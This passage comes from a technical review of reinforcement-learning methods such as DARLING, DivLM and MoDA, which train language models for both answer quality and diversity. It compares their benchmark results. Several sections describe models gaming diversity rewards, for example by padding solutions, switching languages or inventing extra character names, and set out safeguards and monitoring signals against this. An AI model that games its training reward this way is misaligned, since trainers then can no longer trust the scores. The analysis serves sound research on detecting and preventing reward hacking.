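The cosine distance experiment partly tests these protections, because it replaced DivLM's category scores with a measure that is easier to game. Nearly all the resulting stories were coherent (99.9%) and followed the prompt (98.7%), but only 85% were complete, compared with 98.5% under the category scores. The model may have exploited the gate, which allows stories without endings. It may also have had more to learn, since only 11% of its stories were complete before reinforcement learning began.

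This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. DivLM gives diversity a weight of 1, and MoDA's ungated sum also kept its accuracy at that weight. A run of DivLM with cosine distance and no gate would be a better test.

A quality gate works only if the model already writes enough acceptable answers to pass it. Before reinforcement learning, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained the model on fiction, which weakened its ability to follow instructions, and then added back part of the original instruction tuning. When they added back 40% or less, the model either never reached the quality threshold or couldn't stay above it, so it got no sustained training in diversity.

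### A cap on names

DivLM rewards stories for using names that don't appear in the other stories, so a model could raise its score by adding many minor characters to each story. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos prevent this with a cap, $u$, set to the number of names the original model typically uses. When a story has more than $u$ names, its total overlap with the other stories is divided by $u$ instead of the actual number of names.

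Suppose $u$ is 5 and a story has 20 names, of which two appear in all nine other stories and 18 are unique. Without the cap, the average overlap is 2/20, or 0.1, and the name score is $0.9^5$, or 0.59. With the cap, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4, and the score drops to 0.08. A story with the same two shared names and three unique ones also scores 0.08, so the 15 extra names don't raise the score.

A story without names gets the average name score of the stories in its group that have them, which removes a reason to avoid names. If no story in the group has names, every story gets 0.5.

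The cap doesn't stop a model from giving the same characters new names in every story. DivLM's name score rose from 0.58 for the original Llama model to 0.90, but new names would satisfy this part of the reward even if the plot never changed. The scores for genre, style and tone offer some protection, though none of them covers plot. The published ablations don't include a run without the cap, so they don't show how much it contributed.

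### Clipping and conditional credit

DIVER, a method for training models on reasoning problems, combines two other safeguards. Clipping caps the diversity reward, and conditional credit gives that reward only to answers that meet a condition, such as being correct.

Conditional credit prevents a wrong answer from earning a diversity reward. It doesn't prevent padding after a correct answer, because the padded answer is still correct. DARLING already applies this condition on mathematics by multiplying the quality and diversity rewards, but the model trained with the 4-gram diversity reward still learned to pad its solutions.

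Clipping limits how much an answer can gain from the diversity reward, but ordinary GRPO can undo much of this effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and earn 1 each, and the diversity reward is capped at 0.1. If four answers add padding and reach the cap, they earn 1.1 while the others earn 1. Subtracting the mean of 1.05 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 gives the padded answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the cap had been 1. The cap still keeps diversity from outweighing correctness when a group contains wrong answers, and it removes the incentive to add more padding once an answer has reached it.

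### The KL penalty

The KL penalty should discourage sudden changes of language, but its effect depends on the coefficient. Suppose the reference model would switch languages at a certain point once in a million times, and the trained model always does. The natural logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities is about 13.8, so at DARLING's coefficient of 0.001 for open-ended prompts, the penalty reduces the reward by only 0.014. If the switch makes the classifier separate an answer of quality 0.8 from one more member of its group, it adds 0.11 to the reward.

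With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty for the switch would be 1.4, more than any reward it could gain from a product of two scores that never exceed 1. But almost all of that penalty falls on the first few words. Once the text is in another language, the reference model would probably continue in that language, so the rest of the passage adds little. Similarly, the reference model may be unlikely to start a second mathematics problem, but once the problem is there it would go on to solve it, so the solution adds little to the penalty.

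Li and colleagues set the penalty coefficient to 0 for mathematics, so nothing in that run kept the model close to its original behaviour. They didn't repeat the 4-gram run with a penalty, so it's unknown whether one would have prevented the padding.

### Signs to monitor during training

Besides plotting quality and diversity separately, trainers need measurements that neither score uses. A rising joint reward is no evidence that training is going well, and the separate scores may also miss the problem. In the DQO run on GSM8K, both scores would have been high because the answers were correct and their embeddings were far apart. For the documented cases, useful measurements are the amount of text after the final answer, the share of answers in the wrong language, and how often answers begin with the same phrase.

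For short answers, a program or a language-model judge can extract the choice, such as the shop or the number, and count how many different choices a group contains. If the classifier's count keeps rising while the number of different choices stays the same, the model is varying its explanations instead of its choices. Some prompts need different explanations, so this check works best for requests for a single item.

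As a reference point for embedding distances, trainers can use the same embedding model to measure the average distance between answers to different prompts. When answers to the same prompt are almost that far apart, they may no longer have much to do with the prompt.

Tracking each quality check separately also helps. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos retrained the preference method of Chung and colleagues, only 1.7% of the resulting stories were complete, and about 60% contained commentary about the story itself. The stories' average quality score was 0.53 out of 1, and a reader who saw only that average would think they were mediocre and wouldn't know that almost none had a proper ending.

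A second scorer not used in training can reveal text that only the training reward model scores highly, as NoveltyBench did with GLM's preambles. The two scorers should differ as much as possible, because models trained on similar preferences may both score long answers too highly.

Finally, someone has to read the answers. Random samples can miss an exploit while it is still rare. It is more efficient to start with answers whose advantage is much higher under the joint reward than under quality alone, because the diversity score is making those answers more common.

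## What the training experiments found

Li and colleagues tested DARLING on two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They sampled 10,000 prompts at random from WildChat and trained each model for ten passes through them. On each pass, the model wrote eight answers of up to 1,024 tokens to every prompt, so it learned from about 800,000 of its own answers in total.

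### DARLING on Llama models

The experiment measured quality in four ways. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o compares the model's answers to 805 general requests with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the table gives the win rate corrected for length. GPT-4o also judges answers on two versions of Arena-Hard, and the figures for version 2.0 are for its creative writing prompts. On EQ-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the model's responses to 32 demanding creative writing prompts with other models' writing, and the wins and losses are converted into an Elo rating, as in chess. The last row gives the Distinct score on NoveltyBench, out of ten samples per prompt.

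| Measure | 8B untrained | 8B GRPO | 8B DARLING | 70B untrained | 70B GRPO | 70B DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 31.9% | 48.7% | 55.2% | 44.6% | 73.3% | 80.4% |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 win rate | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.8% | 17.7% | 89.7% | 91.2% |
| Arena-Hard 1.0 win rate | 30.9% | 45.5% | 63.7% | 64.9% | 79.2% | 85.7% |
| EQ-Bench Elo | 636 | 659 | 905 | 737 | 1261 | 1531 |
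| Distinct, ten samples | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |

With the smaller model, DARLING mainly preserved variety. Its Distinct score is only 0.21 above the untrained model's, which could be due to chance because Li and colleagues trained one model per method. But GRPO on quality alone lost more than three of the original five different answers, and DARLING avoided that loss while scoring higher on every measure of quality.

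The larger model's answers became more varied, and its Distinct score rose by 44%, from 2.95 to 4.26. But it started much lower than the 8-billion-parameter model, and after DARLING training it still gave fewer different answers than that model had given before any of this training.

Two other methods for keeping variety did less well on the 8-billion-parameter model. DivPO kept a Distinct score of 4.34 but fell below GRPO on all four quality measures. GRPO-Unlikeliness, which gives improbable answers a higher reward, kept a Distinct score of 3.53 and had mixed results on quality.

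Raising the sampling temperature can also make a model's output more varied, without further training. Li and colleagues therefore sampled from the untrained, GRPO and DARLING models at five temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2, and plotted quality against Distinct. At both model sizes, DARLING gave better combinations of the two, so a higher temperature did not let the GRPO model catch up. The quality scores come from NoveltyBench's reward model, which the team considers vulnerable to gaming.

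The Distinct score is a more serious concern because NoveltyBench's classifier was trained on the same human labels as DARLING's. If both classify two recommendations of the same shop as different whenever the reasons differ, the benchmark will count new reasons for the same recommendation as diversity. The two classifiers are separate networks and won't make all the same mistakes, but a fairer test would require a measure built from other data.

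### Whether rewarding diversity raises quality

The paper's boldest claim is that the diversity reward also improved quality. The proposed reason is exploration, meaning that a model has more chances to find good answers if it tries more kinds of answers during training.

DARLING's lead over GRPO in the table above can't establish this, because the two methods also differ in how they calculate advantages. Unlike DARLING, the main GRPO baseline divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify errors in the reward model's scores. To separate the effects of the two changes, Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with all four combinations of them.

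| Reward | Divides by standard deviation | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing | Distinct, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Yes | 48.74% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.57% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity | Yes | 51.64% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity (DARLING) | No | 55.15% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Leaving out the division raises quality-only GRPO to 68.1% on creative writing, compared with 68.8% for DARLING. Each figure has a margin of error of around three points or more. On AlpacaEval, leaving out the division reduces DARLING's lead over quality-only GRPO from 6.4 points to 2.6. A trainer could therefore get most of DARLING's improvement on these two benchmarks without rewarding diversity.

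When training still divides by the standard deviation, the diversity reward raises the model's creative writing score by 8.6 points, from 61.1% to 69.7%. Adding the reward or removing the division seems to bring the model to about the same level on this benchmark, and doing both adds nothing. On AlpacaEval, the diversity reward adds 2.9 points with the division and 2.6 without it. Each gain is small enough to be chance, though their agreement is mildly encouraging.

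The two changes increase variety more together than the sum of their separate effects. Leaving out the division alone adds 0.20 to the Distinct score and the diversity reward alone adds 1.27, while using both adds 3.41. Variety is the stronger argument for DARLING, which gives more than twice as many different answers as a well-tuned GRPO model of about the same measured quality.

Li and colleagues didn't report the better GRPO baseline on EQ-Bench, where DARLING's lead is largest, or for the 70-billion-parameter model. The gaps of 246 and 270 points would mean that DARLING wins about 80% and 83% of direct comparisons under the usual Elo formula. The paper uses normalised ratings, so these percentages are only a guide.

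EQ-Bench may partly measure originality. When the team compared the smaller DARLING model with similarly rated models, its best results were on two items in the judge's rubric, "Interesting and Original" and "Avoids Cliche". Readers of fiction value both, so the gain is worth having, but it isn't good evidence that the diversity reward improves other aspects, such as plot or consistency.

The creative writing benchmarks also differ on how much ordinary GRPO improved quality, so a claim about quality depends on the judge and the prompts. GRPO's win rate on Arena-Hard 2.0 rose from 7.1% to 61.1%, while its EQ-Bench rating rose by only 23 points.

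In mathematics, DARLING solved 3.5 percentage points more problems on the first attempt than GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3.9 points more with a 14-billion-parameter one (the paper's text gives 1.9 for the larger model, but its full results average to 3.9). These results support the exploration argument better than anything from the open-ended tasks, because a program checks the answers and dividing by the standard deviation made almost no difference. They don't show that exploration helps as much when a reward model has to identify the better answer.

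### DARLING retrained on Qwen3-8B

Two other teams have trained DARLING themselves, both on Qwen3-8B and both as a baseline for a method of their own.

Albalak and colleagues used 21,075 prompts from Infinite-Chat, a collection of open-ended queries to chatbots. They chose the prompts that a language model had rated highest for creative potential, complexity and openness. They tested each trained model by sampling 64 answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts. A much larger Qwen model scored the answers' quality out of 100.

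DARLING's quality score was 93.6, compared with 90.5 for the untrained model. Variety hardly changed with training. The average cosine distance between answers, multiplied by 100, fell from 12.3 to 11.7. The Distinct score rose from 18.1 to 20.5 out of 64 samples, but the margins of error are more than three points and overlap.

*Forty Shades of Blue* reports nearly the reverse. After training on 10,000 WildChat prompts, as in the original recipe, DARLING's average cosine distance over four sets of open-ended prompts rose from 0.164 to 0.229. Its quality score fell from 4.58 to 4.00 on NoveltyBench and from 4.03 to 3.73 on HypoBench, where a model proposes a hypothesis to explain a dataset. Accuracy on seven general benchmarks was almost unchanged, at 62.7% compared with 62.9%.

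A second DARLING run, trained on the prompt mixture used for MoDA, raised the average distance further, to 0.312. NoveltyBench quality rose to 5.24, but accuracy on the general benchmarks fell to 57.9%. The choice of training prompts therefore affected whether some scores rose or fell.

These findings conflict less with the original ones than they appear to. Like the model Albalak and colleagues trained, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama gained quality with almost no gain in variety. The Llama result was impressive because variety collapsed under quality-only training, but Albalak and colleagues' comparison has no quality-only run. Such training may cause little collapse in their base model, Qwen3-8B. When *Forty Shades of Blue* trained that model with MoDA's quality reward alone, the average distance on one set of prompts was 0.131, against 0.132 for the untrained model.

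Still, the 70-billion-parameter Llama gained 44% in Distinct and the retrained Qwen model didn't. Part of the reason may be the length of training. Albalak and colleagues copied the original ten passes, but their set of prompts was twice as large, so their model trained on about 211,000 prompts in total instead of 100,000. They tested the model after every second pass:

| Passes through the data | Prompts in total | Quality | Mean distance × 100 | Distinct, 64 samples |
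|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0 | 90.5 | 12.3 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 42,000 | 92.0 | 13.4 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 84,000 | 94.0 | 13.9 | 26.5 |
| 6 | 126,000 | 94.7 | 13.4 | 25.0 |
| 8 | 169,000 | 94.9 | 12.2 | 22.1 |
| 10 | 211,000 | 93.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 |

The original run would fall between the rows for four and six passes, where DARLING's Distinct score is 38% to 46% higher than the untrained model's. This gain is similar to the one on the larger Llama. The published comparison uses the last row, where most of the gain has disappeared.

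But the average distance between embeddings rose by at most 13%, which is within the margin of error. The large gain appears only on the measure that shares its labels with DARLING's training, as would be expected if the model had partly learned to satisfy the classifier. The embeddings could also be understating the gain, because DARLING's answers tend to be long and organized into headings and lists, and similar formatting may make different ideas look alike.

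The update rule is another possible cause. Albalak and colleagues write that all their training is based on GRPO, and the version they describe divides by the standard deviation. They also write that they kept DARLING's original settings, so it is unclear whether their DARLING run included this division. If it did, the division may have greatly reduced diversity, since it lowered Distinct from 5.49 to 3.35 on Llama in the original DARLING ablation.

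They also replaced the Athene reward model with a Skywork model whose raw scores can be negative. Multiplying a negative score by diversity penalizes variety. A run that changed only the reward model, or only the division, would show how much each matters.

Both outside teams had an interest in the result. Researchers know how to tune their own new method, but they usually take a rival's settings from a paper that tested them on a different model. Albalak and colleagues did more than most to be fair. They gave DARLING five times as many passes as their own method, published the intermediate results that make the comparison above possible, and measured variety with a different embedding model from the one used in training. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, by contrast, the diversity tests put a numbered role in the system prompt for all methods, but only MoDA had been trained with such roles.

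Li and colleagues, who developed DARLING, also had an interest in its success, and the ranking of DARLING and DivPO depends on who ran the test. Li and colleagues found DARLING ahead on every measure. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, DivPO beat the WildChat version of DARLING on average distance (0.271 to 0.229) and general accuracy (66.2% to 62.7%).

### Counting answers that are both good and new

Separate averages for quality and variety can hide that the good answers are familiar and the unusual ones are bad. Albalak and colleagues therefore filter the answers before counting them. An answer passes if its quality exceeds the untrained model's average for that prompt and its cosine distance from the nearest of the untrained model's 64 answers exceeds 0.2. The filtered count is the number of semantically different answers among those that pass.

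| Method | Quality | Mean distance × 100 | Distinct, 64 samples | Distinct after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained primer | 91.7 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 26.0 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| Creative priming | 88.2 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| DGRPO with deviation | 77.3 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING with deviation | 88.4 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming with deviation | 85.7 | 33.4 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

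The first four methods had no reward for deviation, which is distance from the untrained model's answers. Creative priming's filtered count was 16.1, about nine times DARLING's 1.8. But DARLING's reward compares answers only with others in the same group, so it did not train the model for the deviation that the filter tests. Adding a deviation reward to both methods raised DARLING's count to 16.4 and creative priming's to 22.8, which reduced creative priming's lead to about 40%.

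That lead is probably real, because each count has a margin of error of about three. Creative priming also matched DARLING's 16.4 without the deviation reward. This makes sense because a hint about what to write changes the prompt and can move the answers away from what the model would otherwise produce. Even hints from an untrained model gave a filtered count of 4.5.

The exact thresholds affect the size of creative priming's lead but not the order of the methods. When Albalak and colleagues varied both thresholds over their full range and combined the results, creative priming's result was 3.6 times DARLING's without deviation rewards and 1.6 times DARLING's with them.

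DGRPO shows why the filter is useful. Its Distinct score of 37.1 is close to creative priming's 39.5, but only 6.0 different answers remain after filtering. Adding a deviation reward lowered its quality score to 77.3, the lowest in the table. The team then tried giving quality more weight. Because the rewards are multiplied, doubling every quality score would have no effect, so they raised the quality score to a power and retrained with exponents of 1.2, 1.5 and 2. The judge's scores stayed between 76.5 and 80.1.

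The sigmoid in DGRPO's quality score may explain why this had so little effect. A raw reward-model score of 0 becomes 0.993, and squaring that gives 0.987, so the exponent barely changes the reward except for answers that score near or below the threshold. If the reward model already scores most of the short, odd answers well above the threshold, changing the exponent will do little to discourage them. Moving the threshold or using a different reward model would be a better remedy to try.

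### Larger groups

The same team also ran DGRPO with larger groups of answers per prompt and kept the deviation reward. With groups of 64, DGRPO generated as many answers per prompt as creative priming did.

| Answers per group | Quality | Deviation × 100 | Mean distance × 100 | Distinct, 64 samples | Distinct after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.3 | 25.6 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 74.7 | 26.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 7.9 |
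| 32 | 81.5 | 28.0 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 69.1 | 33.5 | 28.6 | 24.5 | 9.7 |

As the group grows, quality drops, rises to its best value at 32, and then drops sharply. There is only one result for each group size, so it is hard to tell whether 32 is a real optimum or an unusually lucky run. The margins of error cover differences between prompts, not between repeated training runs.

The two distances changed more steadily. As groups grew, answers moved farther from the untrained model's and closer to one another. A deviation reward could produce this, because it stays just as high when the model repeats an unusual answer. The model trained with groups of 64 may have converged on a smaller range of unusual answers.

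Albalak and colleagues present the decline as support for the creative paradox. Their experiment can't distinguish that explanation from this one, since every run included the deviation reward. Repeating the test with only the diversity and quality reward would help distinguish them, because that reward does fall as an answer becomes common.

### DQO, MoDA, DivLM and PPR-GDE

The results for the other four methods come from different tasks and have different baselines, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable across rows.

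| Method | Model and task | Baseline | Measure | Baseline result | Method's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 100 recommendations of a city | GRPO on quality alone | Different cities named | 2 | 11 |
| MoDA | Qwen3-8B, four sets of open-ended prompts | Untrained model | Mean cosine distance | 0.164 | 0.419 |
| DivLM | Llama with extra training on fiction, short stories | Preference method of Chung and colleagues | Diversity ratings by three people, from 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 3.87 |
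| PPR-GDE | Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, role-play | Same method without the diversity reward | Clusters of responses per prompt | 1.84 | 2.27 |

All four methods increased variety. PPR-GDE has the cleanest comparison because its two runs differ only in the diversity reward. The DQO row is based on a single prompt.

DivLM's figures come from human readers, so they are the most direct evidence in the table that people notice the difference. However, the baseline's stories were poor, which may have lowered their diversity ratings too. Comparing DivLM with the same model trained only on the quality checks would show what the diversity reward contributed.

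MoDA's figure is an average over four sets of prompts, and the gain varied widely among them. Average distance rose from 0.132 to 0.482 on the held-out Infinite-Chat prompts and from 0.144 to 0.547 on HypoBench. On PreScience, where the model proposes a new research paper, it rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, less than with DARLING or DivPO. Quality fell slightly on the two science benchmarks, from 4.03 to 3.80 and from 4.25 to 3.96, but rose on NoveltyBench.

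MoDA's training reward also uses distances between embeddings, so average distance is close to what MoDA was trained for, much as Distinct is close to what DARLING was trained for. *Forty Shades of Blue* includes a second measure, a small network trained to predict whether either of two answers fails to follow from the other. The average score on that measure rose from 0.427 to 0.482. The two scales differ, so the smaller rise doesn't mean that the gain in distance is false, but it is a reason not to interpret an average distance of 0.419, compared with 0.164, as two and a half times as many ideas.

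The paper also reports that MoDA raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on general benchmarks by 10.3 percentage points, from 62.9% to 73.2%. Such a large gain in capability from training for variety would be surprising. Nearly all of the rise comes from three of the seven tests: TruthfulQA (22.2% to 57.9%), HellaSwag (48.4% to 73.4%) and GPQA (41.4% to 52.0%). Scores for mathematics, general knowledge, reading and instruction-following each changed by about two points or less.

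Some of the rise may come from how the models present their answers. The untrained Llama model scored 16.0% on MMLU and 6.1% on GPQA. Both tests offer four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. Scores that far below chance suggest the scoring program often couldn't find a valid choice in the model's text. If training made answers easier for the program to read, scores would rise without any gain in knowledge. The rise also almost vanished when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first, with accuracy at 75.8% before training and 76.8% after, which is consistent with this explanation.

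For a developer, the useful finding is that variety didn't lower accuracy on average. Showing that MoDA improves reasoning would require a baseline trained for the same time on the same prompts with a comparable answer format. The quality-only run is close to such a baseline and scored 63.2%, so the reward did make some difference to accuracy. It remains unclear exactly what the model learned from the diversity part of the reward.

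### Newer and larger models

Albalak and colleagues also tried their primer, which was trained only with Qwen3-8B, on four commercial models. This tests whether hints from a small model trained with a joint reward are useful to stronger models. It doesn't test the effect of training the commercial models with that reward, since their weights never changed.

The paper compares the primer with verbalized sampling, which requires no training. This method prompts a model to give several answers in one response, each with an estimated probability, and to favour the unlikely ones. The table gives Distinct scores out of 64 answers, with the quality score in brackets.

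| Model | Ordinary prompt | Verbalized sampling | Trained primer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 (90.2) | 23.9 (90.6) | 28.5 (94.3) | 44.5 (92.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 (91.7) | 24.5 (92.2) | 18.4 (95.1) | 43.5 (94.6) |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.0 (90.6) | 29.4 (83.2) | 26.8 (91.1) | 45.7 (83.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 (89.7) | 24.8 (85.2) | 32.3 (94.3) | 45.5 (90.0) |

With an ordinary prompt, 64 attempts produced between three and six different answers. Changing the prompt raised that to between 24 and 29. This did not lower quality for the two Claude models, so a developer who uses them could get a lot of variety without training. For the two GPT models, quality fell by 4.5 to 7.4 points.

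The trained primer kept quality up for all four models. After filtering for answers that were good and new, between 10.4 and 21.9 different answers remained, compared with 6.3 to 10.1 for verbalized sampling, a prompting method. When both methods were used, 25.8 to 32.5 remained. Training therefore seems to add something that verbalized sampling alone doesn't provide.

It is harder to judge how much of that came from reinforcement learning, because the team didn't test an untrained primer with the commercial models. But with Qwen3-8B, training the primer with the deviation reward included raised the Distinct score from 20.0 to 45.3 and the filtered count from 4.5 to 22.8.

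The largest model these three papers trained directly with a joint reward is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from 2024. Albalak and colleagues and *Forty Shades of Blue* both trained models with eight or nine billion parameters. Newer and larger models might have more to gain. Before training with DARLING, the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave less varied answers than the smaller Llama, and it improved more with training. The four commercial models also repeat themselves far more than Qwen3-8B does. But two Llama models with one training run each are weak evidence for a trend with size.
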